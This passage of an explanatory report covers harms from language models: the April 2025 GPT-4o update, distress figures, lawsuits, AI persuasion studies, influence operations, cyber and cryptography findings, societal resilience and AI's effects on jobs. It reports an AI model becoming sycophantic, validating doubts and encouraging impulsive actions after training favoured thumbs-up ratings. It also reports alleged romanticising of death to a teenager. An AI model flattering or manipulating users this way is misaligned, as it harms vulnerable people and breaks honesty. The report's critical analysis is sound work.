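Trials of products designed for well-being offer better evidence of benefits, since they include people who did not use the product. Walker and colleagues describe a six-week trial in which 486 American undergraduates either used an AI well-being app called Flourish or carried on as usual. Those with the app became more resilient and less lonely, but it had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In another trial, 134 university students spent two weeks either discussing personal dilemmas with an AI companion or writing a journal, and those with the companion became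 more socially confident. Both trials were short, and neither shows how spending hours a day with a general-purpose chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, trying to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

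The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Training favours answers that score well, and OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests of the update before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the other results. It later called the release "the wrong call".

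The episode shows a weakness in judging a personal product by user satisfaction. A flattered user may click thumbs up for much the same reason the English pupils preferred the chatbot that taught them least. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if users liked the model. It also admitted it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had been less common a year earlier. Its GPT-4 system card had listed overreliance as a risk two years before, but the company had not built a test for it that could have stopped this update.

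### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages are tiny, but Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
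|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. If the shares had stayed the same, 0.15 per cent of the 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 would have been 1.8 million people. These counts are for a single week, and the number of different people over a year would be larger.

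These figures are also rough. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. As with detectors of machine-written text, even a very low rate of false alarms can distort the total when real cases are rare. Suppose that 800,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and the software detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 wrongly, giving the table's total of 1.2 million. The true number would be a third lower.

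Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts. Many people have such thoughts without ever using a chatbot, so some ChatGPT users would have them anyway and type them into ChatGPT because they use it every day. ChatGPT might have made some of the 1.2 million people feel worse, persuaded others to call a helpline and made no difference to the rest, and the count would be the same whichever outcome was most common.

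To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who had different experiences. OpenAI is unusually well placed to do this because it already tests updates on some users and not others. It could check whether signs of distress later became more common in one group. The results it published in October 2025 are about the model's answers instead. It estimates that after an update to GPT-5, 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers fell short of its standards across the three areas. In deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of the new model's answers met those standards, up from 77 per cent. Better answers are worth having whatever the cause of a user's distress, but OpenAI wrote the standards, and the clinicians who rated answers for it agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

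### The lawsuits and what OpenAI has changed

Families are asking courts to determine what happened to individual users, which statistics on all users cannot settle. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that one San Francisco judge is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Mathias had begun using it for schoolwork and other everyday purposes. According to the suit, the chatbot later acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

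A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a product defect. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court, since initial filings often leave out much of what happened.

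State governments have concentrated on what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued the company, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Florida's earlier suit is also in state court, after a federal judge sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Courts in nine states will therefore consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions. A state may be able to win a case about misleading assurances without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

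In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include safety notifications about a teenager's use. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar option, added later for adults, who can name a friend or relative for the company to alert. Both software and trained reviewers look for signs of a serious risk of self-harm. This partly answers a criticism in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), which describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it told nobody, whereas a human therapist would have had to tell someone.

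OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations in which the company's safeguards needed strengthening. By October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations. It has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger from signals spread across many messages, but still describes this as a difficult, long-term problem.

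### Advice for product builders, parents and schools

Some of the most practical advice is for organisations that build products with a developer's model. Korom and colleagues, who include staff of both Penda and OpenAI, attribute success in a clinic to a capable model, a design that suits clinicians' work and an active effort to get clinicians to use it. Their data support the last point. In the first month, clinicians often ignored AI Consult's red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians, had respected colleagues promote the assistant and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. Penda had also made the software faster by then, so it is unclear how much of the improvement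 came from these efforts.

In 2023, OpenAI advised product builders to avoid implying that a model is human. This is sensible on grounds of honesty, but the evidence that it would prevent emotional dependence is weak. In the MIT trial, the engaging voice did not make people more dependent than plain text. Participants who saw the chatbot as a friend were more dependent, but they may have seen it that way because they were already attached to it. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. These make sense if heavy use makes people lonely, but may achieve little if people use chatbots heavily because they are already lonely.

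OpenAI recommends its own controls and notifications to parents. In February 2026 it reported "encouraging engagement from families", which suggests that parents use the controls but not that teenagers are safer. The MIT trial offers little guidance on teenagers either, because its participants were about 40 years old on average. Notifications work only if the software recognises a risk, and parents have to see a reason to use the controls. Habib said of his son's use of ChatGPT, "We were not worried." Families like his would probably gain more from protections that are on by default.

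Developers make their case to schools partly by pointing to pupils' future jobs. In a review of evidence from classrooms, Microsoft (2025) says that employers already expect workers to be able to use AI. It also concedes that there are few large studies, few studies of schoolchildren and no long-term data on learning. That pupils may use AI at work is a good reason to teach them about it, but not evidence that they will learn mathematics better with it. Walker and colleagues advise schools to test each tool for a specific purpose, in their own classrooms, and to check how well pupils later work without it. The later check matters because practice marks alone would have made the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial look like a success.

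## Deliberate misuse and society's resilience to it

The harms in clinics, classrooms and private conversations are mostly unintended, but fraudsters, propagandists and hackers mean to cause harm and try something else when a safeguard stops them. By late 2026 developers had caught many such groups using language models. Experiments had also shown that chatbots can shift political opinions, though there was still little evidence that AI had decided an election. In computer security, attackers and defenders had both become much more capable.

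### Three claims about AI propaganda

Warnings about AI propaganda often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that models can produce persuasive falsehoods, that people use them to do so, and that opinions or votes change as a result. Propagandists might never use a model that can write persuasive falsehoods, or they might use it to publish articles that nobody reads. The GPT-2 study, in which readers found machine-written news credible, provided evidence only about the first claim.

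### How persuasive chatbots are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models, which was told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

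The average effect was 9.4 points. Many people moving slightly could produce that average, so it does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
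|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o) and 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| For two open-weight models, software that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
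| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter, which many people had feared, made very little difference to how persuasive the AI was. Further training mattered more than model size. With the reply-picking software, the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get much of the benefit from a downloaded model that no developer monitors.

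The most persuasive models filled their conversations with claims that sounded like facts, but those claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had started out disagreeing. In those conditions, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven claims, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

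The number of claims a model makes seems to matter more for persuasion than whether they are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest campaigner could therefore use the same technique with true claims.

These experiments support the claim that models can persuade, but the setting favoured persuasion. Participants were paid to take part in a survey, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to spend nine minutes discussing tax with a chatbot. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may be more persuasive, more accurate or both.

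### What propagandists and fraudsters have done

Developers' threat reports show that people use language models for propaganda. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a business that sold influence campaigns and used Claude to run its fake accounts, which interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts in several countries.

Most campaigns have had little effect. OpenAI rates them from 1 to 6 for impact, and few have scored above 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that was supposedly Israeli. It had a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. The campaign was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively few people.

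Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were more successful. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America 5 and an Iranian one 4, the first campaigns it had considered high-impact. The Russian group ran a research centre under the name of an invented woman, Mia Clark, and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It also spread fake audio, including a clip during protests in Bolivia in May in which someone, supposedly a water-company employee, said that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, which the government denied.

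The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Few readers commented on the articles or shared them.

AI was only part of these campaigns. The Russian group had recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these researchers' original work. OpenAI had similarly observed in February, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that these groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that some use several companies' models.

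Covert propaganda also need not be false. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, by OpenAI, describes accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI acknowledged that the wider debate was legitimate but objected to foreign accounts secretly trying to manipulate it. OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it needs data centres, so independent researchers would be better placed to judge how much the campaign mattered.

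The developers' reports give less detail about fraud. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to be in love with the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic could not confirm that an earlier scheme aimed at job-seekers in Eastern Europe had succeeded. The September report spends about 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams. These page counts are a poor guide to which is more common, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases.

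All these reports cover only the groups that used the developer's own models and that the developer caught. They leave out the most careful propagandists and those who run downloaded models on their own computers. The reports therefore show that misuse happens, but not how much of it there is.

### Whether opinions and votes change

Dozens of countries held elections in 2024 amid warnings about AI fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a computer-generated copy of it. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the deceptive material would have been cheap to produce without AI. Their cases came from a list kept by the magazine *Wired*, so they could not include fakes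 that nobody had noticed.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues came closer to measuring votes in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 American presidential election, they had people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. These are large effects for a short conversation, but the researchers arranged the conversations and measured only what people said they preferred.

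The official denial in Bolivia is weaker evidence, because it shows that the fake clip worried the government but not how many people believed it or whether it changed their opinion of the government. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who heard the clip with similar people who did not. OpenAI's rating does not depend on such a comparison.

There is therefore strong evidence that models can persuade and that propagandists use them, but only weak evidence that propagandists have changed votes. The main obstacle to propaganda in 2024 was probably getting people's attention, and lowering the cost of writing does little to solve that. This could change as more people ask chatbots about politics, because a propagandist who could influence a popular chatbot's answers would not need to find an audience.

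### Cyberattacks and the hurry to repair

Language models have changed computer security much more visibly than elections. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly saw no evidence of attackers using its models to gain novel offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025). Six months later, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. By September 2026, Anthropic was saying that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop.

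Anthropic thinks the greater risk from AI is that attackers can carry out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Many commentators worry most about AI discovering new flaws on a large scale. Almost none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models. This may mean that restricting those models worked, although the public had access to one of them for only part of the period. It also means that criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups found weaker models useful enough.

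Defenders have used the same abilities to look for flaws before attackers find them, but fixes have lagged behind, and a fix only helps once people install it. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can study it to learn where the flaw was. Installing every fix immediately is also risky, because a rushed change can break a system that a hospital or bank depends on.

The most serious example so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public, that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would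 not publish their methods.

An ordinary software update cannot fix these weaknesses, because they lie in the underlying mathematics. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with newer ones designed to withstand future quantum computers, known as post-quantum cryptography. The new methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The US government has called for a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will switch critical systems sooner.

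Outsiders cannot check how serious the findings are, but the companies are hurrying their own expensive switch, which is some evidence that they mean what they say. Their secrecy makes sense for now, since a full account would help attackers while most organisations still use the old methods. However, it gives defenders only limited time. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching will also not protect messages already intercepted and stored.

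### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean taking the available AI as given and changing the rest of society to reduce the damage. Changing cryptography before attackers can break it is one example. The paper contrasts adaptation with changing what AI systems can do or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests.

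Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to damage into stages. Somebody uses AI in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Society can intervene before each stage:

- **Avoid:** make the harmful use harder or less attractive.
- **Defend:** if it happens anyway, stop it from causing the initial harm.
- **Remedy:** if the initial harm happens, limit what follows.

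Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt in these ways. A resilient society repeatedly assesses the risks, chooses responses, puts them into practice, and measures whether they work. This process isn't automatic, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Voice-cloning fraud shows how the approach works. Suppose a criminal calls a woman, uses software to imitate her young son's voice, says he has had an accident, and asks her to send £4,000 immediately.

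To help people avoid such calls, phone companies can block those that display a false number, and the police can catch enough fraudsters to deter others. A cloning service could also prevent such calls by refusing to copy a person's voice without their permission, though Bernardi and colleagues would count that as a restriction on the AI rather than as adaptation.

If the call still comes, the mother can hang up and call her son's usual number. Her bank can hold a large first payment to an unfamiliar account and ask her what it is for. Neither step requires telling whether the voice is real, which may be impossible if the copy is good.

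Once she has sent the money, her bank can refund her, warn other banks about the account that received it and ask the receiving bank to freeze that account. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally.

No single measure has to be perfect. Suppose a gang tries to make 1,000 such calls and, without any protection, 5 per cent of the people called would lose £4,000 each.

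- With no protection, 50 people lose a total of £200,000.
- If phone companies block 300 calls, 700 get through and 35 people try to pay.
- If the banks' checks stop 15 of those payments, 20 people lose a total of £80,000.
- If the banks then refund half of that, customers bear £40,000.

Unlike the other measures, the refunds move £40,000 of the loss from customers to banks without taking any money from the gang, unless the banks also recover the payments. But having to pay refunds gives banks a good reason to improve their checks.

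According to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), resilience can mean keeping an existing system going or changing to a different one. A bank that identifies customers by voice could keep doing so and buy software to detect copied voices, or it could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. The second option is more disruptive but will keep working as the copies improve.

### What developers and their critics advise

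Developers' advice on resilience is mostly about AI literacy, provenance marks, early access for defenders and sharing information about incidents. Bernardi and colleagues, most of whom do not work for AI companies, recommend much the same measures.

AI literacy means teaching people what AI can do and where it fails. Specific habits, such as calling a relative back to check that it was really them, are probably more useful than the general scepticism that OpenAI recommended in 2019. If people believe that anything might be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and a badly designed awareness campaign could increase it.

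A provenance mark records where a picture or recording came from and whether anyone has edited it. A newspaper could use one to help prove that its photograph is genuine. The mother on the phone would still have had no warning, because criminals have no reason to mark their fakes and ordinary calls carry no mark either. A missing mark will be grounds for suspicion only if most honest material is marked.

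There is more evidence for giving defenders early access, since Anthropic's partners found and repaired real flaws before the public had access to a similar model. Bernardi and colleagues explain that the most capable systems are usually ahead of the widely available ones, so defenders who get them first can look for weaknesses that most attackers cannot yet find. Large organisations with staff to make repairs benefit most, while a small water company may receive a long list of flaws and have nobody to fix them.

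Sharing information about incidents helps because a single campaign can involve several models, websites and social networks, and each company sees only part of it. Anthropic gave the authorities and other companies information about the operations described in its September report, but it decided what to share and when sharing was appropriate.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further than the developers in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), calling resilience "the most neglected component today" and saying it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model has no safeguards or malicious people have it. The related Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments can improve resilience without extraordinary measures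 such as restricting what companies may release, but accepts that governments have so far been reluctant to invest.

The claim that resilience is neglected is plausible, but the neglect is hard to measure. According to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 27 per cent of spending on climate change goes to adaptation, but nobody seems to have a similar figure for AI. Kapoor and colleagues were also announcing a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap.

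A harder problem arises from Kapoor and colleagues' own view that people and organisations change slowly, which they believe will limit how fast AI transforms society. Banks, hospitals and governments would have to change to become resilient, while a gang of fraudsters can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. If they are right about the pace of change, society's defences may lag behind attacks for years. This is a good reason to start building defences early, but also a reason to keep restrictions on the most dangerous models in the meantime.

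### Who should pay for resilience

Resilience can look like a way of making the public deal with the harm from developers' products. In the telephone fraud, the phone company pays for call blocking, the bank pays for fraud checks and refunds, and the mother has to learn to distrust her son's voice, while the company that made the cloning software may pay nothing.

This complaint is justified when a developer could have prevented the harm more easily than the public. It is much easier for one voice-cloning service to ask for the voice owner's permission than for millions of families to agree on a password. A developer that skips such a safeguard and recommends public awareness instead is shifting its burden to the public. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to safeguards, not a replacement, and also ask companies to test models before release and widen access in stages.

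Society needs to be resilient to misuse even if some developers are very careful, because other people can build similar models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models that each took more computing power to train than GPT-3. A bank has to prepare for misuse of any of them, including those whose developers will never respond to it.

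One group can pay for a defence that another carries out. Under Britain's refund rule, banks pay for fraud they did not commit, because they are well placed to stop the payments. A government could charge developers on similar grounds and spend the money on help for small organisations. Because a fake voice could rarely be traced to a particular model, the charge would probably have to fall on developers in general, perhaps in proportion to revenue. Careful companies would then pay for careless ones, and a group that gives its model away would pay little or nothing. Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and private companies to fund adaptation, but do not say how to divide the bill.

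The case for charging developers is weaker in cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found have always existed, and someone else might have found them and kept them secret. Billing the two companies for every bank's new encryption would be odd. Asking them to help hospitals, town councils and small firms switch to new encryption is more reasonable, because work with their own models showed why the change is urgent, and few of these organisations can move as fast as an AI company.

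## Work: productivity, exposure and displacement

Language models can also take work away from people even when no one misuses them. By late 2026 AI agents could complete far more paid work than a year earlier, yet American employers were still adding jobs overall. The main sign of harm was slower hiring of young people into occupations where models can do many of the tasks. Economists disagreed about how much of that slowdown AI had caused.

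### Why exposure does not mean job loss

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could speed up substantially. Productivity is how much a worker produces in an hour. Displacement is the loss of existing jobs or new openings because AI does the work.

A highly exposed worker may not become more productive, because the employer never buys the model or because checking its output takes as long as doing the task. Higher productivity may not lead to displacement either. Suppose a bank's call centre receives 10,000 calls a week and each worker can handle 100, so the bank needs 100 workers. If a language model lets each worker handle 115 calls, the bank needs only 87 workers. But if shorter waits encourage customers to ring more often, and calls rise to 11,500, the bank needs 100 workers again.

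Displacement can also happen without any gain in productivity. A bank that has high expectations for an AI assistant might stop hiring before installing it, then find that it doesn't work very well.

### How researchers estimate exposure

The most widely used estimates come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study published in March 2023 by researchers mostly at OpenAI. They started from O*NET, an American government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without any loss of quality. Each task received one of three labels:

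- E1: the model alone could halve the time.
- E2: the model could do so only with added software, such as a program that lets it search a firm's own records.
- E0: neither would be enough.

The study combined these labels into three measures of exposure. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, and the highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. The middle measure gives E2 tasks half weight (E1 + 0.5 × E2) because added software requires extra investment.

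Take an occupation with ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0.

- Lowest measure: 2/10 = 0.2
- Middle measure: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4
- Highest measure: 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6

The same occupation is therefore one-fifth or three-fifths exposed, depending on how much weight the software gets. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the work would take 40 per cent less time, because the exposed tasks might fill most of the week or only a few hours of it.

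Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. The share in the second group ranged from 3 per cent for the model alone to 49 per cent with all the added software. These 2023 forecasts covered what models and future software could do, not when employers would adopt them or how many jobs would be lost. The human raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated, so they could easily have missed what makes a task difficult.

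### What people use models for

Usage records can show which tasks people use language models for. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), written for the first release of the Anthropic Economic Index, used software to match about four million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37 per cent of the conversations but about 3 per cent of American workers. In 43 per cent of conversations, people handed the task over to Claude, which the index calls automation. In the other 57 per cent, they worked on the task with Claude, for example by asking for comments on a draft.

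The index covers only Anthropic's users, who probably write more code than most people. It also can't be used to tell whether someone is at work, because a student who asks Claude to fix a program looks much like a professional programmer. The conversations don't show whether the program later saved anybody time.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduces a measure called "observed exposure", which combines ratings of which tasks models could do with Anthropic's data on which of those tasks people bring to Claude, giving more weight to automation. The measure matches US government projections of which occupations will grow slowly, while the capability ratings alone do not. This is only modest support, since the projections are themselves forecasts.

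Massenkoff and McCrory, who work for Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. According to TechInformed, they did find tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations.

### Trials of faster work

Controlled trials can measure productivity directly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as a press release or a sensitive email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. This group finished in 40 per cent less time than the other half, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher.

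The gains were smaller in a real call centre. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The rollout was gradual, so the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

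Programmers have also been more productive with AI in large trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

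A model can also make people perform worse on tasks it handles badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with GPT-4 and 758 management consultants. On tasks suited to the model, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster. On a business problem the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

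The best-known trial to find a slowdown comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20 per cent. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

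METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the original group now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4 per cent less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR could therefore no longer measure the speed-up precisely, but the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to newer tools.

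### The Remote Labor Index

In most of these trials a person used a model to help with a task, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether an agent can do a whole job alone. It uses 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that professionals had already completed for pay. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

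An agent doesn't have to succeed every time to take work from freelancers. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200, and that running an agent and checking the result would cost $30. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost depends on how often it succeeds:

- At 2.5 per cent: $30 + 0.975 × $200 = $225
- At 41.3 per cent: $30 + 0.587 × $200 = about $147

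The client would have lost money using the best agent of 2025, but would cut its costs by about a quarter using the best agent of 2026 and hire the freelancer for 59 of every 100 projects. In this example, trying the agent saves money once it succeeds more than 15 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that clients can recognise bad work, but someone who needs an architect may not be able to. The index also leaves out projects that require discussion with the client or teamwork. Salaried employees spend much of their week on these activities, so the score is more informative about freelancers than about office staff.

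### Young workers in American payroll data

The most influential evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' middle measure of exposure and divided them into five groups.

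Researchers found no widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This figure compares occupations and is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap between occupations.

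Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Base pay changed little, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

Employment fell mainly in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it, and was flat or rising where people mostly work together with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models are better at replacing textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, than knowledge from experience. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

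The gap is much smaller in a national survey, which is the biggest reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13.2 per cent relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 per cent in the American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Few firms in the ADP sample have fewer than 10 employees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement* that the two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, and that part of the difference comes from revisions to the survey.

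### Employers who adopted AI and employers who did not

If AI is replacing young workers, employers who use it should be cutting back on them more than employers who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of everyone's earnings and hours.

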